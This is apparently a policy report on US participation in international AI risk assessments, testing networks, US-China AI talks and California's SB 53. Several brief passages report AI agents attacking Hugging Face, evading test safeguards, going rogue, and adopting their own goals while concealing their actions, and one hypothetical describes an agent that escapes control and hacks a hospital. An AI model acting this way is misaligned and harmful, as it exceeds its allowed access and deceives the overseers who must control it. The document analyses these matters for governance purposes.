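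The companies have their own interests. Common standards would impose similar costs on their rivals, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record on preventing these risks. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace. Bengio said that the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions".

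These interests are a reason to discount the companies' promises about their own conduct. They matter less for the narrower claim that governments need common ways to measure AI systems. Bengio agrees with the executives on this claim, and the administration's instructions to CAISI partly support it. Government testing institutes already do this work, and the United States remains in their Network.

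## The case for working only through technical networks and direct talks

A government could have good reasons both to stay in the Network and to refuse to endorse the Report. Under this middle position, the United States works with chosen partners on how to measure AI systems and exchanges warnings with China about serious incidents, but does not endorse broad assessments of risk. No American official has set out this position as a doctrine, but it describes fairly well what the United States did in 2026, and officials at CAISI and the State Department have each given part of the reasoning for it.

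### The reasons officials give

On 13 February 2026, the day after the United States voted against the Panel's members, the US testing body, CAISI, announced an international agreement on AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part in the Network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Lauren Lovelace had just cited authoritarian influence at the UN as a reason to oppose the Panel, but CAISI could cite the same concern in favor of the Network because neither China nor Russia is a member.

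Jacob Helberg of the State Department expressed a similar preference in June 2026. He spoke of working with partners on "the identification of real-world harms that are worthy of coordination", Nextgov reported. Governments can often agree that a cyberattack or a deepfake has done harm without agreeing on a forecast about future AI. They would still need evidence from many countries to decide which harms deserve joint work, and Helberg did not say where that evidence would come from.

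Working only through technical networks and direct talks appeals to the US government because it keeps control. It chooses its partners, decides what to disclose, and does not have to defend text on which Bengio had the final say.

### The Network from San Francisco to Seoul

The Biden administration hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST credits CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, with founding the Network. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

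Joint tests were part of the work from the start. For the San Francisco meeting, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. In 2025 members extended the joint tests to AI agents. These exercises are mainly useful for comparing methods. If two teams ask a model the same questions and get different scores, they can look for the cause in their own settings, such as how many attempts they allow or how they mark a partly correct answer.

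CAISI hosted another meeting of the Network in San Diego in December 2025. Members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Howard Lutnick had removed "safety" from CAISI's name six months earlier, so the Network's new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay, though neither government has said so.

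CAISI seems to have kept most of its influence after giving up the leading role. According to NIST, the consensus in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, for independent evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the guidance as building on existing publications, "most notably NIST AI 800-2", the American guide. The United States can point to its influence on this guidance, which it cannot do for the Report because its comments there were private.

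### What the institutes agreed in February 2026

In an automated evaluation, software gives a model a large set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. These evaluations are cheap and quick to repeat, but small choices can change the results. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight practices that the Network's members agree on.

To test whether a model can find security flaws in software, for example, evaluators first write down the claim they want to check. Then they decide whether to measure the best performance they can get from the model, using good tools and carefully written prompts, or the performance an ordinary user would see. They read transcripts to catch faulty results, such as a low score caused by a broken tool. They also estimate the uncertainty in the scores and design the test to resemble real use. Since safeguards may fail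 in one language and hold in another, evaluators consider several languages and cultures.

The remaining practices concern reporting. Evaluators should describe each test separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it, and state the main findings in words a non-specialist can follow.

Few testers would object to any of this, which helps explain why ten members could agree on it. The members' discussions with industry also raised five open questions. By July, members had published papers on three of them.

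| Open question | What makes it difficult | Later paper by a member |
|---|---|---|
| Should evaluators use risk models, which explain how a measured ability could cause harm? | Some tests only measure performance on a public benchmark | None listed in July |
| What should evaluators test first? | They have limited money, staff and time | France: start with the decision that the test will inform, and use light tests to see where deeper ones are needed |
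| What should they publish? | Details that let others check a test may also help someone misuse a model | Canada: publish as much as possible, but withhold items such as sensitive weapons or cyber data |
| How flexible should report templates be? | Evaluations vary widely | None listed in July |
| How should they test whole AI systems as well as the underlying models? | Testers have not settled on good methods for systems such as agents | Singapore: build realistic test environments and judge how the system reached its result |

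The question about risk models matters most for the middle position. A high score on a virology test supports a conclusion about biological weapons only if someone explains how a novice could use that knowledge, what other obstacles remain, and how well safeguards work. The Report has to make these judgements. The Network's members have agreed on how to produce a sound score, but not that every test needs an account of the harm it is meant to warn about.

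### Direct talks with China

China, the other main developer of frontier models, is outside the Network, so American officials need another way to discuss risks with it. The two governments held official talks on AI in May 2024, and in November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Direct engagement on AI safety then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

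An essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), argued for resuming direct talks between the United States and China on AI just before Trump visited Beijing that May. It acknowledged that previous dialogues had failed, but said that American models had begun to find software flaws that experts had missed for decades, that Chinese models would probably soon do the same, and that people could misuse either country's models anywhere in the world.

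Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold talks on AI between their governments. China's Foreign Ministry announced this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon after the summit that Washington had issued no similar statement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

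The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held it under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they met in New York, where the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

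On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI", or super intelligence, and a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

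Three days before the announcement, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg saw a mismatch between the administration's public stance and its private diplomacy. The two are easier to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to universal bodies and will discuss dangers with a rival when he can set the terms. But on the day he received Xi, he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", so his interest in the dialogue may not go far beyond warnings.

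### How an incident channel could work

If an American company lost control of an AI agent and the agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and might not know whether the U.S. government had ordered it. Washington could quickly tell them what had happened, which model was involved and how to stop it. To do this, the two governments would not need to agree on how dangerous AI is in general.

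The United States and China would need to agree on when to send an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what should follow an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries had no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Without such agreement, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

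Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, identified the same gap. After speaking to people involved in the talks, it set out possible subjects for the November session in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said officials should define a major risk and a serious loss of control before they attempt more complex rules. It also said they should agree on which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one.

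Unofficial talks may have done some of the preparation for official ones. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, describes a meeting in Dubai in November 2025. More than 30 participants, including Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side meant by "loss of control". Experts were still working on basic terms in their thirteenth round of talks, so government negotiators are unlikely to settle them in a single meeting.

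### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for the next session on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would have brought China into some of the Network's work.

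When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination on the security risks of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced the presidents' agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The agreement seems broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

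It is unclear whether officials held the separate session due that month. In his remarks after the trip, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent mentioned neither a session nor a working incident channel. Abiri's opinion article of 24 November for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as set for that month.

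Officials may have met without publicity. The September session became widely known only when China's commerce ministry mentioned it a few days later. But even if they did, neither government has published a definition of an incident or announced an exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether small forums agree more easily and act faster

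The Network's work supports the view that countries can agree on measurement more easily than on risk. In early 2026 the United States and the European Union disagreed sharply over AI regulation and cast opposing votes on the Panel, yet their testing bodies approved the same list of practices. They could agree because the list does not require anyone to judge how dangerous AI is or what governments should do about it.

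Testing is not completely separate from regulation, however. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, and the EU belongs to the Network. An American official who fears that European regulators will use the Report should therefore have some of the same worry about shared tests. CAISI would presumably answer that the United States does better to help write the testing methods than to leave them to others, but the same reasoning supports commenting on drafts of the Report.

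The evidence that small groups act faster is weaker. The Network's ten members took 15 months from their first meeting to publish a list of agreed practices, and another five months to complete their first guidance document. The Panel's 40 members wrote a report on the whole field in about three months. The comparison is a little unfair because the Network also ran joint tests and changed its focus during that time. But the Panel's members could publish without any government's approval, and the number of governments that have to agree seems to affect speed more than the size of the group.

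Direct talks have not been especially quick either. Trump and Xi agreed to them in May, and officials held the first session four months later. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A working channel could carry a warning in minutes, far faster than any assessment, but by late November neither government had publicly shown that one was operating.

Rivalry will probably limit what the United States and China discuss. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Both views favour modest agreements and suggest that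 American officials should not rely on Beijing to disclose the results they would most want to see.

### What these forums leave out

A health minister in Ghana who wanted to know whether AI makes biological attacks more likely would get little help from either forum. The minister's staff could learn from the Network's guidance how to run a sound test, but they would need access to the models, specialists and money. The US-China dialogue has published almost nothing. The Report, by contrast, gives them a free account of the tests others have run and what conclusions those tests can support. Many other governments are in a similar position, because the Network has only one African member, Kenya, and does not include India or any Latin American country.

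Even a government with excellent testers needs someone to compare their results with the rest of the research. A laboratory score may conflict with the results of a trial involving real users, or with what police find in criminal cases. Neither the Network nor the US-China dialogue regularly reviews all that evidence.

Technical networks and direct talks largely leave out social and economic harm. A benchmark can measure how well a model writes software, but not how it affects the wages of junior programmers. For that, economists have to study employers and workers over time, and reviewers have to compare their findings. American and Chinese officials could discuss jobs under the phrase "risks and benefits," but Bessent's public agenda covered testing, incidents and human control.

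A supporter of the middle position could reply that the United States does not need to fill these gaps itself, because Bengio's team and the Panel will publish anyway. This is a reasonable defence of withholding endorsement, but the policy then depends on other governments continuing to pay for assessments that the United States can read for free.

The incident channel may depend on them too, because American and Chinese officials need a shared idea of what counts as a serious loss of control. The Report already offers both countries a common description of the evidence, and a Chinese government nominee can comment on its drafts, as an American one could. If negotiators started from that description, they could spend more time on when and how to send a warning.

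The United States could have taken the middle position without voting against the Panel's members. It could have let the appointments pass and still kept its most sensitive work for the Network and the talks with China.

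## Do scientific assessments lead to regulation that slows AI development?

American officials who distrust international assessments fear that experts will publish an assessment, lawmakers will use it to write rules, the rules will apply to American companies, and those companies will develop AI more slowly as a result. The fear is justified only if all four steps happen, and it is a reason not to participate only if American participation makes at least one of them more likely.

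Neither the Report nor the Panel recommends policy. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Panel's co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. But lawmakers can still attach a legal duty to a finding from a neutral text, and California's lawmakers did something close to this.

### From the Report to California's SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. He objected that the solution was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. He asked three scholars, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to lead a group that would supply the evidence.

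The group published its findings in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that they "build directly upon" the first edition of the Report, and they adopted its three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption to the labour market. They also quoted its account of the evidence dilemma, but drew a policy conclusion that Bengio's team had not. Because the evidence was thin, they favoured policies that would produce more of it, such as public disclosures by developers, access for outside researchers and reports of harmful incidents. They took no position on any particular bill. Bengio was one of the draft's reviewers.

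In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, amended a newer bill, SB 53, to incorporate the state group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. SB 53 became law that September. Its opening legislative findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), refer twice to the group's work but never name the Report.

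The Report's influence is still visible in the wording. Legislators wrote of "malicious uses and malfunctions", two of the Report's three categories of risk, and gave the examples of "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". Bommasani and colleagues had used almost the same words to summarise the risks for which the Report found growing but unclear evidence. Legislators left out the third category, systemic risks, which includes risks to jobs and the environment.

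So lawmakers did use the Report indirectly, and it helped to shape a statute even though it made no recommendations. This supports the sceptics' argument. Whether the statute slows AI development depends on how burdensome it is.

SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law does not require developers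 to get the state's permission to train or release a model.

SB 1047 would have gone much further than SB 53, requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors every year. Another analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and its approach as very light-touch. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, legislators also dropped a provision that would have let the state's attorney general update SB 53's main definitions. The state's Department of Technology can recommend changes, but the Legislature must approve them.

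Whether the assessments made regulation heavier depends on what it is compared with. California ended up with a lighter law than SB 1047 after Governor Newsom insisted on better evidence, but he had vetoed SB 1047 before the state group started work, so the group did not stop that bill. Compared with having no law, the assessments probably added duties, because Wiener wrote the group's findings into a bill that was already before the Legislature. This second comparison is fairer to the sceptics, and it shows they are right that assessment led to regulation, though the regulation was mild.

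Other states followed a similar pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had gained little support, while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law.

### The EU's code of practice and Chinese law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's chapter on safety and security. The code's clearest connection to the Report is Bengio. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists him among the nine chairs who led the drafting. He could bring what he had learned from the Report into the code without citing it.

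But the Report cannot have caused the underlying obligations, because the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, before the first full edition came out. At most, the Report affected how companies meet duties that legislators had already imposed. Tanner and colleagues note that in summer 2026 the EU deferred the Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Those rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, so the delay is weak evidence about the regulation of frontier models, but it shows that lawmakers can relax AI rules while assessments of AI risks accumulate.

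It remains unconfirmed that Chinese law uses the Report's risk categories. Chinese officials had the chance to learn them, since China nominated an adviser to the Report. But "misuse" and "malfunction" are obvious categories for the dangers of a technology, and a Chinese regulator could arrive at them independently. A legal text would show borrowing only if it cited the Report or repeated something as distinctive as the list of risks in SB 53.

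### What followed the IPCC's reports

Sceptics can find stronger support in the history of climate policy. When the UN established the IPCC in 1988, it asked for a review of the science and for "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate" (quoted in Bommasani). Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992, two years after the IPCC's first report, and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, two years after the second. Kyoto set legally binding emission targets for developed countries. Bommasani describes all six rounds of IPCC reports as closely tied to high-level climate policy.

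The order of events does not prove that the reports caused the treaties. Some American officials were open to a climate convention before the IPCC existed, and governments created the panel partly because they were already considering a convention. Still, the reports probably made some difference, since negotiators had asked for them and used them.

A government can endorse a scientific assessment without committing itself to a related treaty. American delegates helped approve the IPCC's summaries throughout the 1990s. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that exempted developing countries from new commitments or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year, but the United States never ratified it.

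American companies with power stations or factories in Europe still had to comply with the EU's carbon market from 2005. This kind of foreign regulation should worry sceptics of AI assessments most, because foreign governments control access to their own markets. But the United States could not have prevented it by refusing to endorse an IPCC summary, just as it could not prevent it by refusing to ratify Kyoto.

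The AI bodies are also further from treaty-making than the IPCC was. The IPCC's founders asked it for possible responses to climate change, while Bengio's team and the Panel's members only assess the evidence. That limit will be harder to keep in the Panel's planned brief on how well governance instruments work, because if its members find that one kind of rule works and another does not, many readers will treat the finding as advice.

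### The proposals of September 2026

In September 2026, governments and the UN Secretary-General called for much stronger international oversight than either assessment body provides. If they based these proposals on the assessments, that would support the sceptics' case much more strongly than the California example does.

Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement on 21 September, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces in full. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, but the United States did not sign. The number of countries had risen to 21 a day later, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

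At the General Assembly the next day, António Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent oversight" in the words of Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In November he urged states to develop the framework within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported from a summit on AI safety in Barbados.

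| Date | Speaker | Main request | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Guterres | A shared view of when powerful systems need stronger safeguards | Warnings from people who build AI |
| 21 September | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing before release; shared incident reports; exploring a new international institution | AI systems evading test safeguards and entering real systems; warnings from scientists and executives |
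| 22 September | Guterres | A multilateral framework; countries leading in AI to share information on new risks | AI agents "going rogue" |
| 23 November | Guterres | The framework within a year, with independent oversight | Risks becoming clearer as AI grows more powerful and spreads |

The reasons are mostly incidents and warnings. The joint statement names neither the Report nor the Panel. Guterres told reporters that the world could not ignore concerns raised "especially by those on the frontlines of the development of AI", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

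In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for more oversight, and Sam Altman agreed within hours. Hallas (2026) noted in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the leaders' statement echoed Anthropic's proposal for a global body.

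The assessments had some relevance. The Panel's members published their brief on the Hugging Face attack as the General Assembly opened, and the scientists whose warnings the leaders mentioned may well have included Bengio. UN officials also want the Panel's findings to influence political decisions. In a United Nations release about the Panel's first report, the technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill called the problems it describes "impossible to set aside". Guterres called shared AI rules essential on the day the report came out, according to *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (Massoud, 2026).

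But in September 2025, months before the Panel had any members, Guterres had told the Security Council that he wanted global regulatory frameworks. He was using the Panel's findings to support a position he already held. If neither assessment had existed, governments would still have known about the attack from Hugging Face's account and heard American executives asking for limits. The September proposals would probably have come anyway, perhaps with less agreement on the details.

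The leaders only asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds, so their proposal is still some way from binding anyone. A government that dislikes the idea can argue against it in any negotiations that follow.

### Whether American endorsement changes foreign rules

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that having the United States' name on an assessment gives it more authority abroad. There is some support for this in how Bommasani and colleagues presented the Report as a high-quality source, partly by noting that 30 countries had nominated its advisory panel. Broad government backing evidently helped to persuade them, although the United States was only one of the 30.

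Seven months after the second edition came out without American backing, leaders of 20 countries called for mandatory testing. The American refusal did not prevent that call, but a rough comparison of the two editions can't show much more, because the incidents of summer 2026 changed the politics at the same time.

Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU had all joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance in June, but the three governments and the head of the European Commission still signed the September statement. They were willing to follow Washington on supply chains but not on oversight. Canada signed too, even though the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI, as BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) noted.

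The federal government has better ways to influence the rules its companies face than withholding its signature from the Report, which does not affect their reporting duties. Under SB 53, for example, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting as a substitute for the state's requirements, provided it is at least roughly as strict. A company could then comply with California's reporting rules by following the federal standard. Writing such a standard would change what developers have to do.

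### Costs that can be measured

Nobody appears to have traced a measured slowdown in AI development to the Report or the Panel. SB 53 is the best place to look for one, because its link to the Report is well documented and it specifies what companies must do.

Developers were already doing much of what the bill requires. A California State Senate press release from Wiener's office says the bill turns developers' voluntary commitments into law. A company can meet the disclosure rules with the system card it normally publishes when it releases a model. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Lawyers still have to check the documents and staff have to investigate incidents on a deadline, but compliance seems unlikely to delay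 a frontier model by much.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, argued in November 2026 that heavier rules, such as those in a plan by Amodei, could cost far more. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists the plan's main elements: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that the requirements impose fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

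Sacks has a good point about fixed costs, and the waiting period would slow development by design. But the proposal came from the head of an American AI company. It also differs from SB 53, whose thresholds exempt most small developers. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

The delays that companies and officials have acknowledged so far have had causes other than the Report. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently chosen to push back its release schedule and delay the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. In another case, the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model.

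AI capabilities and investment have grown very quickly since the Report's first edition in January 2025, which rules out the Report having caused a dramatic slowdown. Overall progress cannot show whether it caused a small one, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without the Report.

### What evidence would settle the matter

Researchers could begin by looking for an assessment's influence in the drafts of laws. A citation does not show that the assessment changed anything, or even that whoever cited it had read it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the evidence in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. They warn that the influence of such comments is hard to trace. They cite an earlier analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies'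 references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

Research shows that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties rely on largely separate science. Only 5% of the papers they cited were cited by both sides. If lawmakers mostly choose studies that suit them, they may cite an assessment to support rules they would have written anyway. To measure an assessment's effect, researchers would therefore have to compare drafts of a bill from before and after lawmakers read it, to see which duties they added or removed.

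California will soon provide a test of whether scientific assessments influence AI regulation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must review recent evidence and recommend whether to change the definitions that decide which companies SB 53 covers. The law tells officials to consider scientific literature and international standards, so they could cite the Report in recommending that the law cover more developers or fewer. Either result would be easier to trace than anything in the law's history so far, because the recommendations and any amendments will have dates and authors.

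Comparing how foreign lawmakers cite the 2025 and 2026 editions would help show whether American endorsement matters. It probably does if they cite the 2025 edition much more and mention American support when they do, and probably does not if they cite both in the same way. Interviews with the officials who draft the laws would also help, since they may care about the government names on the cover without saying so in a bill.

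To measure how SB 53 has affected developers, economists would need companies' records of staff time, legal fees and release dates from before and after the law took effect. They could compare developers just above the $500 million threshold with those just below it, but so few companies train frontier models that the result would be imprecise. Better evidence might come from a single developer, if it could show that it had held back a finished model only to meet a requirement that lawmakers took from an assessment. Sceptics do not yet have a complete example of this kind.

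## Are the assessment bodies independent enough to be trusted?

People on both sides of the American decision cite the quality of the assessments. Lauren Lovelace complained that the UN had chosen the Panel's members without enough transparency. According to a United Nations transcript, Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, told reporters in July that the first report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it did not prescribe policy. To judge between them, an outsider has to know who could influence the text and what safeguards would prevent them from doing so.

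### Government backing and scientific freedom

An assessment needs two kinds of trust, which Oweke calls political legitimacy and scientific credibility in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments see a body as legitimate if it responds to their priorities and represents countries like theirs. Its credibility depends on rigorous methods and on authors who are free to publish evidence that governments dislike. Measures that build one kind of trust can weaken the other. Scientists may stop believing the findings if ministers can edit them, but ministers may ignore an assessment they have no part in.

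The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity deal with this by giving governments and scientists separate jobs, but this makes their assessments slow. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and a biodiversity assessment about three, by which time a description of AI capabilities would be badly out of date.

Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the Panel's independence from governments was contentious. His bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence and largely got their way. Lovelace later warned that authoritarian governments might influence bodies like the Panel, but the Panel's design already gave them less access to the text than an IPCC-style design would have.

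### Rules that the founding resolution left open

Oweke writes that governments adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed operating principles for the Panel. At the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and settle disagreements. The Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out such rules themselves. In February, Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish their procedures.

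Yoshua Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the members had split into seven working groups, according to a United Nations transcript. He said each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions, and its meetings were also open to all members.

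This openness makes it harder for one or two people to add a claim to the text unnoticed. But it does not show outsiders what happens if, say, six of the 40 members reject a finding. The members might vote, add a note or drop the passage. The Report's published rules at least let a government's nominee ask to have a dissent noted. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its own threshold for consensus and explain how it treats minority views.

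Outside review is another weak point for the Panel. Ressa said its members wrote the July report in about a month and a half. Briefing the Assembly shortly before publication, Bengio spoke only of "potentially" setting up a way to consult outside experts. The Report's drafts, by contrast, go through two rounds of review.

The Panel's September brief on the Hugging Face attack appeared as an "advance unedited version". Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so the findings most likely to make the news may be the least checked. The press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), repeats that the UN does not review or approve the findings. It gives no rules on evidence, dissent or conflicts of interest, and the members do not appear to have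 published a full set of rules elsewhere.

### Employers, a state bank and donors

Four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, by Oweke's count. The limit of two members per nationality does not prevent this, because the companies employ people from many countries. Joëlle Barral, the only member from France, is an executive at Google DeepMind, but the list of members in the July report gives her country and not her employer. The limit of two members per affiliation does at least stop one company from filling several seats.

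Barral's case shows why Panel members' employers matter even if nobody acts in bad faith. In September a journalist asked Panel members about former AI company employees who had said the technology could kill everyone. Barral answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). She may well be right, and both co-chairs made related points at the same event. But her employer benefits if the public is less afraid of AI, so readers should know where she works and whether she helped write passages about Google's models.

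The European Union is stricter and bars anyone who works for an AI provider, or has a contract with one, from its scientific panel. Even that may not be enough. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a submission from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, argues that AI providers have spent years funding think tanks and academics, which makes conflicts of interest impossible to manage. The EU has more reason than the UN to be strict, because its experts can set off legal action against a company. A similar ban at the UN would exclude from the Panel some of the few people who have seen frontier development from the inside. A rule that members step aside when colleagues discuss their employer's products would suit the UN better.

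Ukraine objected to the Russian member over an alleged role in managing a state-owned bank, which raises the same problem, but with ties to a state instead of a company. The United Nations summary of the February meeting records no reply from Russia. The July report warns that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture", so the Russian and Chinese members did not keep that subject out. However, nobody outside the Panel can tell whether an earlier draft was blunter.

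The UN's general answer to these charges, given on its FAQ page, is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. But Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations. Other scientific bodies vary in how they handle declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Keeping declarations private is therefore not unusual, but the Panel has a problem because it has not shown the public who checks them or what happens when a reviewer finds a conflict.

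There is even less information about funding. The July report names the donors but does not give amounts or conditions, or separate cash from in-kind support. Ahmed (2026) reported on 25 September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

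That is a real conflict, since a damaging finding could lose an OpenAI investor money. It has not obviously softened the Panel's findings. Four days earlier, the members had published a brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents that an investor in the company would be unlikely to welcome. They concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions.

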